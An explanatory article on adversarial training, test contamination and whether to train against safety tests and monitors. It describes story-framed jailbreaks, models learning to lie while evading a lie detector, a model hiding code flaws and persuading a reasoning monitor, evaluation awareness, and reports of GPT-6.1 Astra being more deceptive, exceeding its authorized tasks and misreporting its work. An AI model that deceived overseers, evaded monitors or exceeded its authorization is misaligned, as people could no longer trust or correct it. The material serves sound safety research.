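# Adversarial training and the measurement of robustness when test data enter training

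## What a held-out robustness test is and how it stops being one

Adversarial training is meant to improve a machine-learning model's robustness, its ability to keep answering correctly when inputs are unusual, damaged or hostile. Developers search for inputs that make the model fail, pair them with the right answers, and train the model on the pairs. Researchers developed the method largely on image classifiers, which name the object in a picture, and chatbot developers now use it too.

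Developers can use a set of inputs that a model gets wrong either to measure the model's robustness or to improve it through adversarial training. Once they have trained the model on that set, a good score on it is weaker evidence that the model will handle new inputs.

### Why a score on unseen data means anything

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the desired answers on a set of examples. Accuracy on those examples is a poor guide to later performance, since a model with enough weights can store them. Developers therefore split their data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set (also called a development set) for comparing versions of the model, and a test set, which they hold back to estimate how well the final version will do in use.

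The justification takes a few lines of probability. Suppose future cases, each an input x with a right answer y, come from some source that produces them in fixed proportions. Statisticians call this source a distribution. Let f be the model and L(y, f(x)) the loss on one case, which for plain accuracy is 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong. The quantity of interest is the expected loss on a random future case:

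generalization error = E[L(y, f(x))]

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has the whole distribution. But a developer can draw M test cases from it and average the losses:

average test error = (1/M) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(y_M, f(x_M))]

Each term has an expected value equal to the generalization error, and so does their average. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is too high on some test sets and too low on others but right on average. With 1,000 test items and a true accuracy of 90%, the typical error from chance is about one percentage point.

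The argument needs two conditions. First, the test cases must come from the same distribution as the future cases. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* describe this assumption as big and "usually wrong". Second, the developer must have chosen f without consulting the test cases. Otherwise f depends on them, and the terms in the average no longer have the right expected value.

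### Out of distribution, relative to what

Distribution shift occurs when the cases a model is used on come from a different source than its training data. The new cases are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates several kinds of shift with a system that recognises office staff. An employee may turn up in a party costume when the training pictures showed only office clothes. She may wear a colleague's jacket, which is worse if the system has come to rely on jackets. Or she may wear a mask of someone else's face, a shift that somebody chose because it defeats the system.

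An ordinary test set gives no information about any of these. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, describes generalization in the usual sense as doing well on more data from the same source, and says there is no good reason to expect the same performance on data from elsewhere. A robustness test therefore has to include data from a different source.

Whether a robustness test is out of distribution (OOD) depends on the model being tested. ImageNet-C consists of photographs from ImageNet, a curated collection, with added noise, blur and similar damage. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that this damage was new to earlier classifiers, which had trained on ImageNet's undamaged pictures. Later models train on LAION, an enormous collection scraped from the web that includes many noisy, blurred and badly compressed pictures. Although ImageNet-C has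 not changed, it is no longer OOD for these models.

A test is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a particular model's training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, defines a dataset as OOD for a particular model if its estimated overlap in meaning with that model's training corpus is statistically negligible.

Many models also train in two stages, first on broad pretraining data and then on narrower data for one task, and the data from both count as training data. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) calls inputs PT-OOD if they fall outside the final task's categories but were already in the pretraining data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes that a drop in score on such a test may reflect the test's distance from everything the model trained on, including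 the pretraining data, rather than from the task data alone.

When a commercial model's training data are secret, nobody outside the company can check whether they overlap with the test data. For such models, *OODBench* treats a drop in performance as a sign that the data are OOD. This is weaker evidence, because a test can be hard for a model even when the data are familiar. High scores are ambiguous too. Li and colleagues note that a model that solves a supposedly OOD test almost perfectly either generalizes very well or was not facing OOD data.

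### Adversarial examples and threat models

A classifier that names 940 of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly has a clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs it gets right, of 94% (the numbers here and below are invented). For each photograph, an attacker then computes faint brightness changes that push the classifier towards a wrong answer. A person looking at one altered picture still sees a delivery van, but the classifier labels it "parrot". The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed or composed to make a model fail. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where C is the classifier, y the right label and x_adv the altered picture, an untargeted attack succeeds when C(x_adv) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only when C(x_adv) = y*, where y* is the label the attacker wanted, such as "parrot".

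Robustness results mean little without stated limits on the attacker. An attacker with no limits could paste a photograph of a parrot over the van and count the new label as a success. A threat model sets the limits by specifying the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the van, the goal might be any wrong label, the knowledge might be complete access to the classifier's weights (white-box access), and the capability might be to shift each pixel by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also includes the attacker's computing effort. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a robustness claim with no threat model is often either impossible to disprove or contradicted by any trivial experiment.

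If the classifier still names 510 of the 1,000 photographs correctly under the strongest attack anyone tried within those limits, its robust accuracy is 51%. This is an upper bound, because a better attack may lower the figure but can't raise it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. If the attacker targeted only the 940 photographs that the classifier originally named correctly, the rate is 430 out of 940, or 46%.

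The same terms apply to chatbots, with some adjustment. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse help with making weapons, and an attacker hides such a request inside a short story whose characters explain the procedure to each other. People call this a jailbreak. Text has no pixels to limit, so the threat model might let the attacker send any text of up to 2,000 words, see only the replies (black-box access), and try each request ten times. If 60 of the 2,000 attempts on 200 forbidden requests work, the attack success rate is 3% per attempt. But if those 60 successes fall on 40 different requests, the rate is 20% per request. Both figures are correct, and a report that gives one without saying which is close to useless. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns, in its discussion of attacks on robots and other machines, that rates from different threat models are not comparable either.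 The chatbot's counterpart to clean accuracy is the share of permitted questions that it answers properly. Readers need that number too, because a chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

### Three ways to lose a held-out test

A robustness test is held out if neither its items nor others of the same kind were used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. The condition on kind is stricter than ordinary practice, where a test set should resemble the training set because it estimates performance on similar data. A robustness test measures how a model copes with what its training did not cover, so new items of an old kind are not enough. What counts as a kind is partly a judgement. The usual unit is the attack family, a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism, but people can disagree about whether a jailbreak written as a play belongs in the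 same family as one written as a story.

The simplest way to lose a held-out test is to train on its failures. The developer takes the 60 successful jailbreaks, writes a refusal for each and trains the chatbot on the pairs. Adversarial training does this systematically, usually generating new attacks as the model changes; in its formal version, it minimises the loss under the worst change to each input that the threat model permits. When the developer runs the test again, the jailbreaks succeed less often, which shows that the training had an effect. If the developer also writes fresh story-framed requests, the new score is a fair estimate of how often story framing will work from now on, which is useful if users send such requests. But the score is no longer evidence of how the chatbot handles other attacks, such as requests in cipher or requests spread over ten innocent-looking messages.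 Before the training, resistance to story framing was some evidence of how the chatbot handles disguised requests in general, because nothing had prepared it for stories in particular. Afterwards, the training on stories is a more immediate explanation for that resistance.

A test can also stop being held out when a developer uses it to choose between versions of a model, even if none of its items enter the training data. For example, he might train twelve versions of a chatbot, run the jailbreak test on each and keep the best. Or he might fail a version, change a setting and try again until one passes. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes how information from the test then reaches the model through the evaluator rather than through the data. The score is still a rough guide to how the chosen version handles this kind of attack, and no version can have memorised the items. But it is no longer an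 unbiased estimate, because part of the best version's lead is due to luck. If the versions differ in which attacks they resist, the choice also favours whichever one happens to suit this test.

Sources disagree about how strict to be about this. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course handout, recommends using test data ideally only once. Mucsányi and colleagues go further and count any decision based on test results as use of the test data, even if other people published those results. They accept that almost every public benchmark is already compromised by that standard, but add that researchers need some way to compare methods and can only try to compromise their test sets less. When judging a single claim of robustness, it is useful to know how many times the developer consulted the test before reporting the score.

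The remaining way is contamination, where test items or their close relatives get into the training data unnoticed. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, describe several ways this happens to tests of programming skill, and jailbreak tests are vulnerable to the same ones. People copy a public benchmark into other repositories, and web scrapers collect the copies. Developers train on synthetic data, text written by an earlier model, and that model may reproduce test items it saw in training. Outsiders run the benchmark on a commercial model through its public interface, and the company later trains on its usage logs. Image tests can be contaminated without any copying, because ordinary blurred photographs in the training data are close enough to the test items. Matton and colleagues note that leakage has the same net effect whether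 or not anyone intended it. But a developer who deliberately trains on failures knows which ones and can disclose them. After unnoticed contamination, the score still measures how the model performs on those items today, but nobody can tell how much of it comes from preparation. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares this to an exam in which a weaker student may simply have crammed better.

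### Copies, paraphrases and new items of the same kind

How much damage this does depends on what entered the training. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines an exact duplicate as training data that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate poses the same problem in different words, so learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Both differ from a training item that is of the same kind as the test items but duplicates none of them.

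| What the training data contained | Example for the story-framed jailbreak test | What a good score still shows | What it no longer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | The same prompt, with a refusal attached | The model gives the right response to that exact text | That it would respond correctly if a word changed |
| Paraphrases | The same forbidden request and the same plot, reworded | The model handles that request in that disguise, whatever the wording | That it handles other requests or other plots |
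| New items of the same kind | Other forbidden requests inside other stories | The model resists story framing, including stories it did not train on | That it resists attacks that work differently |

The problem is also easier to find in some rows than in others. A search for matching strings of words catches copies but misses paraphrases. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) explains that changing the word order or substituting synonyms keeps the meaning but removes the match. Careful developers therefore run several checks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for instance, combines a search for identical passages with a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. But even a good check for duplicates can't be expected to flag an item with a new story and a new request. Deleting or replacing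 test items doesn't help in this case either, so the developer needs a test built on a different mechanism.

When a model trains on duplicates of some items in a benchmark, its gains can extend to the benchmark's other items but not to related benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, and the term is useful for robustness as well. A chatbot that has learned to refuse harmful requests inside stories has made a real improvement, but a narrower one than the word "robust" suggests.

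A developer who has trained a model on every attack they know still needs to estimate how it will handle the ones they don't. One objection is that familiarity with the test cases does no harm if the training covers everything. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system trained on every person alive, which never has to generalize to a stranger and whose users are happy with it. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a similar position on language models, that developers may do better to bring all common tasks into the training data than to hope for generalization beyond it. This argument has some force for ordinary use, but it is much weaker against attackers, because they look for whatever the training left out and there is no complete list of ways to disguise a request, as there could in principle be of faces.

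## Choosing between a pass-fail test and a training signal

A developer can use a test that exposes bad behaviour as a gate, by training the model without the test, running it at the end and discarding any model that fails. She can also use it as a training signal, by penalising failures during training or adding corrected failures to the training data. Both uses favour models that pass, but in 2025 Matt MacDermott argued that they differ in more than strength. His argument is about alignment, meaning that a model's aims match what its developers intended whether or not anyone is checking, but the arithmetic applies to any property that a test measures imperfectly.

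### MacDermott's example

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises MacDermott's example of a developer who has a list of training ideas, most of them bad. A model trained with an idea picked at random has a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer also has a fairly good test, which 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But the test is easy to evade, because a small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails can make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

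Suppose she uses the test as a gate and, whenever a model fails, throws it away and tries another idea. Out of 1,000 runs, about 100 give an aligned model, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 give a misaligned model, and 90 of those pass too. So 180 models pass, and half of them are aligned. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

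The 0.18 in the denominator is the overall pass rate, so she needs an average of 1/0.18, or about 5.6, training runs for each model that passes. Raising the chance from 10% to 50% this way is expensive for a very large model.

Now suppose she adds a penalty for failing the test to the loss. Training lowers the loss through small changes to the weights. For a misaligned model that fails, the smallest change that removes the penalty is one that lets it pass while still misaligned, because becoming aligned would take a much larger change. In the extreme case, all 1,000 runs now produce a model that passes, but still only 100 of the models are aligned. The chance that a model that passes is aligned is then 10%, the same as before she ran the test.

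The 50% figure follows from the assumptions by arithmetic. The 10% figure is less certain because it depends on a prediction about which way training will push the weights, and it could be too high or too low.

A pass-fail test selects among existing models, and misaligned ones get through at the test's ordinary error rate. Using the same test as a training penalty creates new models, and the misaligned ones it creates are those the test misses. Similarly, a restaurant inspector who checks the freezer unannounced learns something about the whole kitchen, but learns only about the freezer if the owner knows in advance that nothing else will be checked.

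The gate's usefulness depends, though, on how often training produces an aligned model and how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones. If just 1% of runs give an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, then odds of 1 to 99 become 2 to 99, and the chance of alignment after a pass is about 2%. Retrying doesn't improve that figure, because every model that passes has the same 2% chance of being aligned. A better test would improve it, as would several mediocre tests if their errors are independent. With the original figures, two independent tests of the same quality would turn odds of 1 to 9 into 9 to 1, a 90% chance of alignment, and would take about 11 runs per model that passes both.

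### When all the ideas fail together

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, so that one idea's failure implies nothing about the next, and the developer can keep going until something passes without lowering the value of the pass. This probably doesn't hold at a real company, where the same people tend to think up all the training ideas and apply them to much the same data and the same kind of network. Many of their ideas will probably work if alignment turns out to be easy, and perhaps none will if it turns out to be hard.

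In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list gives an aligned model and a 90% chance that none does. A single run that passes still implies a 50% chance of alignment, by the same calculation as before. But now the developer retries until a model passes. If every idea works, she gets a pass almost at once. If none does, each misaligned model still has a 10% chance of passing, so she gets a pass after ten runs on average. Since she ends up with a passing model either way, having one is no evidence that the ideas work. The chance of alignment is back at 10%, even though she never trained on the test.

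The remedy is to count the failures. If the first pass comes on run k, the k − 1 runs before it failed. Each of those failures had a 10% chance in the easy world and a 90% chance in the hard world, so the odds of alignment after the pass are 1 to 9^(k−1).

| First pass comes on | Chance of alignment if runs are independent | Chance of alignment if all ideas succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
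| Run 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Run 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Run 3 | 50% | 1.2% |
| Run 4 | 50% | 0.14% |

In the right-hand column, a single failure cancels everything the later pass adds, so a developer in that position should stop after the first failure and look for a different kind of idea. If she commits in advance to at most three runs and reports only that a model passed, the chance that the model is aligned is 29%. With a limit of ten runs, it is 15%. A reader who knows the number of failures can estimate that chance much more accurately, because he can tell a pass on the first run from a pass on the tenth.

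Real projects fall somewhere between the two columns, and nobody knows where. So a claim that a model passed a safety gate is incomplete without the number of earlier versions that failed it and a description of how much the versions differed. The number also matters because reusing a gate to choose among versions causes statistical overfitting.

Developers can also use failures to improve the list of ideas, which is more productive than just counting them. If the ideas differ in quality, a developer can use small runs to find out which ones usually fail and drop those before the expensive run. That raises the 10% itself. It lets some information from the test into the choice of method, but much less than a penalty applied at every training step would let in.

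### When training on the test wins

MacDermott's 10% rests on the assumption that training on the test leaves the share of aligned models unchanged. One reply to him starts by dropping it. Bayes' rule has a convenient form for this purpose, in which the odds of alignment are the chance that a model is aligned divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

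With the gate, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the fraction is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the odds afterwards are even. Training on the test can lower the fraction to 1, because every model passes, but it can also raise the odds before the test. If the penalty makes 60% of runs come out aligned, a passing model has a 60% chance of being aligned, even though the test is now worthless as a measurement. The developer also needs only one run to get a passing model, compared with an average of 5.6 with the gate. In this example, training on the test breaks even with the gate when 50% of runs come out aligned. If aligned models are still three times as likely to pass, the break-even point falls to 25%.

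So training on a test destroys information about the model but may also improve it. Which effect is larger depends on whether the property is easier to acquire or to fake when the penalty applies. Early in training, a model may lack the skill to fake anything, and the habits it acquires then may persist. A capable model late in training may easily evade the same test. The outcome also depends on what the rest of the training rewards. The similarity in weights between a failing model and an evading model doesn't determine the outcome if the main objective already strongly favors one of them.

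Some tests do harm in either role. Suppose a developer gives higher scores to models that admit fewer mistakes. A dishonest model that admits nothing will outscore an honest one with a few small faults. The fraction in the formula is then below 1, so a pass lowers the odds of alignment, and the developer would do better to release the first model she trains than to filter with this test.

The choice also depends on budget. The gate in MacDermott's example rejects 82% of runs. If a company can afford only one run and will release the model even if it fails, the gate cannot prevent a bad release. The effect of training on the share of good models then matters more to that company than the quality of the final measurement. This reasoning does not apply to a company that is willing to release nothing.

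### Experiments with lie detectors

There is some evidence on how often training on a test produces the property it tests for and how often it produces evasion. OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for visible reasoning that revealed cheating could learn to keep cheating without showing it in its reasoning. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, looked for the conditions that determine which outcome occurs.

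Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with some background facts, a question about them, and a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. The lie detector was a simple statistical classifier that read a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. They trained it on 5% of the data, assuming that expensive, careful labellers had marked the lies in that portion.

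The detector then helped simulated cheap labellers judge the rest. These labellers chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, but strongly preferred the truth to a lie that the detector had flagged. The model's best strategy was therefore to lie without setting off the detector, and the training never removed that incentive. Cundy and Gleave wanted to know whether models would find this strategy.

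The accuracy of the detector made the largest difference to whether the trained model lied. When the model learned from scores on its own answers and the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the model ended up deceptive on the great majority of questions, often more than 85%. With a sensitive detector, the same procedure produced a mostly honest model. In one comparison on 100 prompts, a model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied 8% of the time, while one trained with a detector that caught 57% lied 93% of the time.

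The amount of exploration also mattered. A model that tries out its own answers can stumble on a wording that gets past the detector and then learn to repeat it. Cundy and Gleave also used a method that learns only from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, which gives the model little chance to find such wordings. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detector accuracies. They became somewhat more deceptive as the detector got worse, but without the sudden jump.

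The remaining condition was a penalty for drifting from a trusted starting model, which developers normally add to keep the text fluent. With a detector that caught around 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but deception returned when the penalty was weak. When the detector caught around 90%, the penalty made much less difference.

These results fit MacDermott's picture in one respect, since training against a test that was easy to evade produced evasion. They also show that how easy a test is to evade depends partly on the training method, because the same detector can be safe to train with under one method and useless under another. The results give some support to the reply to MacDermott as well. Under some conditions, training with the detector in the loop produced a model that told the truth even when lying undetected would have earned more reward.

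The exact thresholds may not hold in other settings. Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and simulated labellers, and their test questions came from the same source as the training questions. Most of the experiments used a single model with eight billion weights, which is small by current standards. Its makers had already trained it to be honest, so it had a favourable starting point, far from MacDermott's 10%. The detector also read every answer through the original model's activations, so a model in training could evade it by changing its wording but not by changing how it represented a lie internally. If the detector read the activations of the model in training, both kinds of evasion would be possible. Cundy and Gleave say it is unclear whether the approach would work for much larger models, which may need fewer examples to find a weakness in the detector.

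Cundy and Gleave found that a deceptive model's answers scored just low enough to escape the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above honest answers. A developer could have caught those with a stricter threshold, though it would also have raised more false alarms. The model had learned to evade the specific threshold used in training. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend additional monitoring that plays no part in training, along with detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, methods that limit exploration, and a strong constraint that keeps the model close to an honest starting model.

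### Which tests to train on and which to keep

If training on a test sometimes works, a developer with several tests has to decide which to train on and which to keep as pass-fail tests. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for training on some of them, and possibly many. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, and a monitor checks that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.) Developers already train models on imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour, such as scores from human or AI judges, and according to the essay, current models are fairly well aligned in most contexts as a result. Neel Nanda, who researches the internal workings of models, similarly argues that it is an open empirical question which signals are safe to train on, and that a general ban would rule out methods that might prove valuable.

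The essay also suggests that a model may be unable to evade several different tests at once. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to hide flaws in code. When a monitor checked only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws. When the only monitor read the reasoning, the model used the reasoning to persuade it that the code was harmless. But when Anthropic trained against both monitors together, the model could not use its reasoning to do better without alerting one of them. If that held generally, good behaviour might be the easiest way to satisfy a varied enough set of tests. However, this is one result about one type of misbehaviour, and the essay calls for caution and for fresh safety evidence on each new method.

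The essay also notes that a developer who finds misbehaviour has better options than a penalty. She can fix the faulty exercise that made cheating possible, or leave the offending examples out of the training data. She can also identify the principle the behaviour violated and train the model to reason from it. These options reward concealment less directly than a penalty for getting caught does.

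Opponents think this underrates what a developer loses. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects even to training on human judgements of a model's answers, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and leaves behind the problems that are hardest to see. Others accept some training on tests but insist on keeping a detector out of training, which Bronson Schoen, quoted in the essay, calls the central requirement. If a developer trains against her best detector and the bad behaviour disappears from view, the obvious explanation is that the behaviour is now hidden, and she has no way left to rule that out. Schoen also complains that companies reverse the burden of proof by treating a method as harmless until somebody shows that it causes concealment.

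The essay agrees that a test is far more informative if it played no part in training, and that it may be very important to keep some tests in reserve. But it would accept reserve tests that resemble the training tests more closely if that lets the developer train out more bad behaviour. It argues by analogy that parents don't usually leave their children untaught in some situations just to check how the rest of the upbringing is going, though it admits the analogy is imperfect.

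Schoen has the stronger argument about evidence. Only a test kept out of training can check the claim that training on varied tests leads to good behaviour and not to hidden misbehaviour. His position allows training on some tests, but not all of them, and training on even one can weaken the evidence. With two independent tests of the same quality as MacDermott's, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned if both are used only as gates. If training on one makes it useless as a test, a model that passes the other has a 50% chance, unless the training also raised the share of aligned models.

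The reserve's independence matters more than its size. Nanda gives the example of probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, as the lie detector did. If a developer trains a model against a fixed probe, she can probably train a new probe afterwards for evaluation. If she keeps retraining the probe as the model changes, the model may stop representing the behaviour in any form that a probe can read, and a new probe would then fail too.

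### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave a public example of a gate in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on describing its work to users. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but does not name them.

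The cause seems to have been a trade-off between persistence and asking permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a reduction in what Jain called "model laziness", a tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. A more persistent model can also be more likely to continue when it should ask permission. This kind of failure is difficult to patch example by example, because the same disposition produces both the behaviour customers want and the behaviour OpenAI rejected.

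Up to this point OpenAI was using its tests as MacDermott recommends. It trained a model, the model failed and the company did not release it. How useful the tests are afterwards depends on how the company responds to the failures. It could abandon the training recipe and try a substantially different one. The tests would then keep most of their value, reduced somewhat by the recorded failure. It could also look for the cause, for instance a reward that favoured finishing tasks over asking permission, and change that. The test results would then have influenced the new model through the engineers' decisions, but the model would not have been trained to produce the particular responses that the tests check for. Or it could turn the failed transcripts into training examples, with the right behaviour written in, and run the same tests again. As with the story-framed jailbreaks, a pass would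 then be weak evidence about other kinds of situation. It would be even weaker evidence of honesty, since a model can learn to write a report that looks complete without becoming more candid. Anthropic's training on honeypot scenarios, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, raises the same difficulty.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after holding back its predecessor, GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the release but leaves open whether GPT-6.1's failures guided the new model's training. The newsletter thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model. On most alignment evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the last version OpenAI had released. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when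 reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of evaluation awareness, which is recognising that it was, or might be, under test.

The return to roughly the earlier level on most evaluations may reflect a real repair. It may also be partly due to the model's greater awareness of tests, since a model that recognises a test can behave well during it. The worse result on omitted obstacles is a little reassuring about the tests. If OpenAI had trained directly on all of them until they could no longer detect anything, uniformly good scores would be more likely than a decline in honest reporting, which is close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1.

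OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment tests on obeying restrictions and on deception towards users, along with outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The outside evaluations are good candidates for the reserve, provided that OpenAI doesn't train on their results either. To judge the November release, readers would most need a record of which tests shaped the training, which ones OpenAI consulted when choosing between versions, and how many versions failed before one passed.

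### A procedure for deciding

A developer who has just watched a model fail a test can work through four questions before she puts the failures into training.

Whether to train on a failure depends partly on whether the failure is narrow. A narrow failure has a cause that the developer can state, and correcting it doesn't reward concealment. If an assistant books meetings in the wrong time zone, training on corrected bookings is safe enough, because the model can pass the test only by getting the time right. If the assistant conceals that it skipped part of a task, the failure is broad. It can recur in any kind of work, and a tidier report could reflect either more honesty or better concealment.

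One question is whether the developer can list every case of the failure. If an assistant must never delete any of twelve types of file, she can train on all twelve, and a good score on them still measures what she cares about because little lies outside the list. She cannot list every way an assistant might exceed its authority, or every disguise for a forbidden request, so a score after training on such failures measures only the part that the training covered. She should normally train on a failure that is both narrow and enumerable, since she loses little by doing so. For any other failure, she needs the remaining two questions.

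A developer should consider how easily a model could evade the test. She can look for the easiest change that would turn a fail into a pass, and ask whether it would also be an improvement. A test that runs the finished program is harder to evade than one that reads the model's description of it. Cundy and Gleave's conditions for training on a test are a reasonable guide: a detection rate above 90% on the relevant kind of data, limited exploration by the model, and a strong constraint keeping it close to a trusted starting model. If she is unsure, she can train a small, disposable model against the test and examine the result with a different test. If the small model learns to evade the original test, she should use it only as a pass-fail test. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that the test is safe to train on, though a more capable model may still find a way to evade it.

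Before training on a test, a developer should check whether she has another, independent test. It should work by a different mechanism, so setting aside half of the items from the same test is not enough. If she has an independent test, and the test she plans to train on is hard to evade, she can train on that one and use the independent one as the pass-fail test. If she has none, she should build one before she trains on her only test, because a test designed afterwards by people who have studied the same failures is likely to share its blind spots.

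If she keeps the test as a pass-fail test, she should set the pass mark and the maximum number of runs in advance, record every failure, and treat each one as evidence against the whole family of methods that produced it. She also has to decide before the first run what will happen if nothing passes. A company that has already promised customers a release date will find it hard to withhold a failed model, and someone will most likely end up training on the failures.

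## How adversarial training is done

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model thousands of times while training it, to get a steady supply of failures to train on. Most details of the method come from work on image classifiers between 2014 and 2020 and need some changes for text.

### The min-max objective

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

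min over θ of E_(x,y)~D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, x is an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ from S, the set of changes that the threat model allows (for instance, shifting each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps). L is the loss of a model with weights θ on the changed input. The inner "max" selects the allowed change that raises this loss the most. E averages these worst-case losses over D, the distribution that inputs and labels come from. The outer "min" selects the weights that make this average as small as possible.

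Ordinary training is the special case in which δ is always zero. If the worst-case loss were close to zero on every input, no change δ in S would fool the model, so it would be guaranteed to resist every attack within the threat model, including ones not yet invented. The developer can't compute the inner maximum for a large network, so she uses a search that may miss the worst change, and she averages over her training examples instead of over D.

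### The inner step for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two inputs, the inner step takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the weights are (2, −1), so the score is 2x₁ − x₂, and the classifier labels an input positive when the score is above zero. The input (0.3, 0.1), whose true label is positive, has a score of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the classifier labels it correctly.

The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.2. The first weight is 2, so he lowers the first coordinate from 0.3 to 0.1. The second weight is −1, so he raises the second coordinate from 0.1 to 0.3. The score falls from 0.5 to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the label flips. He can't lower the score further, because he has already moved each coordinate as far as allowed in the direction that reduces it. The total drop is 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6, so a positive input is safe from this attack only if its score is above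 0.6.

In the outer step, the developer adjusts the weights. With the hinge loss, a common choice for linear classifiers, a training step on a positive example that scores below 1 adds a multiple of the input to the weights. The table compares a step on the original input with a step on the altered one, using a multiple of 2 in both.

| Training step | New weights | Score on the original input | Score after the worst allowed change |
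|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1) | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| On the original input | (2.6, −0.8) | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| On the altered input | (2.2, −0.4) | 0.62 | 0.10 |

Training on the altered input gives a wider margin under attack and a narrower margin when there is no attack. Most of the difference comes from the second weight, which shrinks further and leaves the attacker less to exploit.

### Projected gradient descent

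In a neural network, the effect of one pixel on the output depends on all the others, so nobody can read the worst change directly from the weights. But the attacker can compute a gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss at the current input. The fast gradient sign method computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by the full allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. This gives exactly the change worked out above for the linear classifier, but it often misses the worst change for a neural network because the gradient changes as the pixels do.

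Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed range around the photograph.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has left the allowed range to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
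5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train the network on the result with the original label.

As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are x_(t+1) = Π[x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y))], where α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient and Π is the projection. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with a limit of 8 brightness levels, a step size of 2 and seven repetitions. A pixel of brightness 120 could therefore end anywhere from 112 to 128. If it started at 125 and brightening always raised the loss, it would move to 127 and then to 129, and the projection would bring it back to 128.

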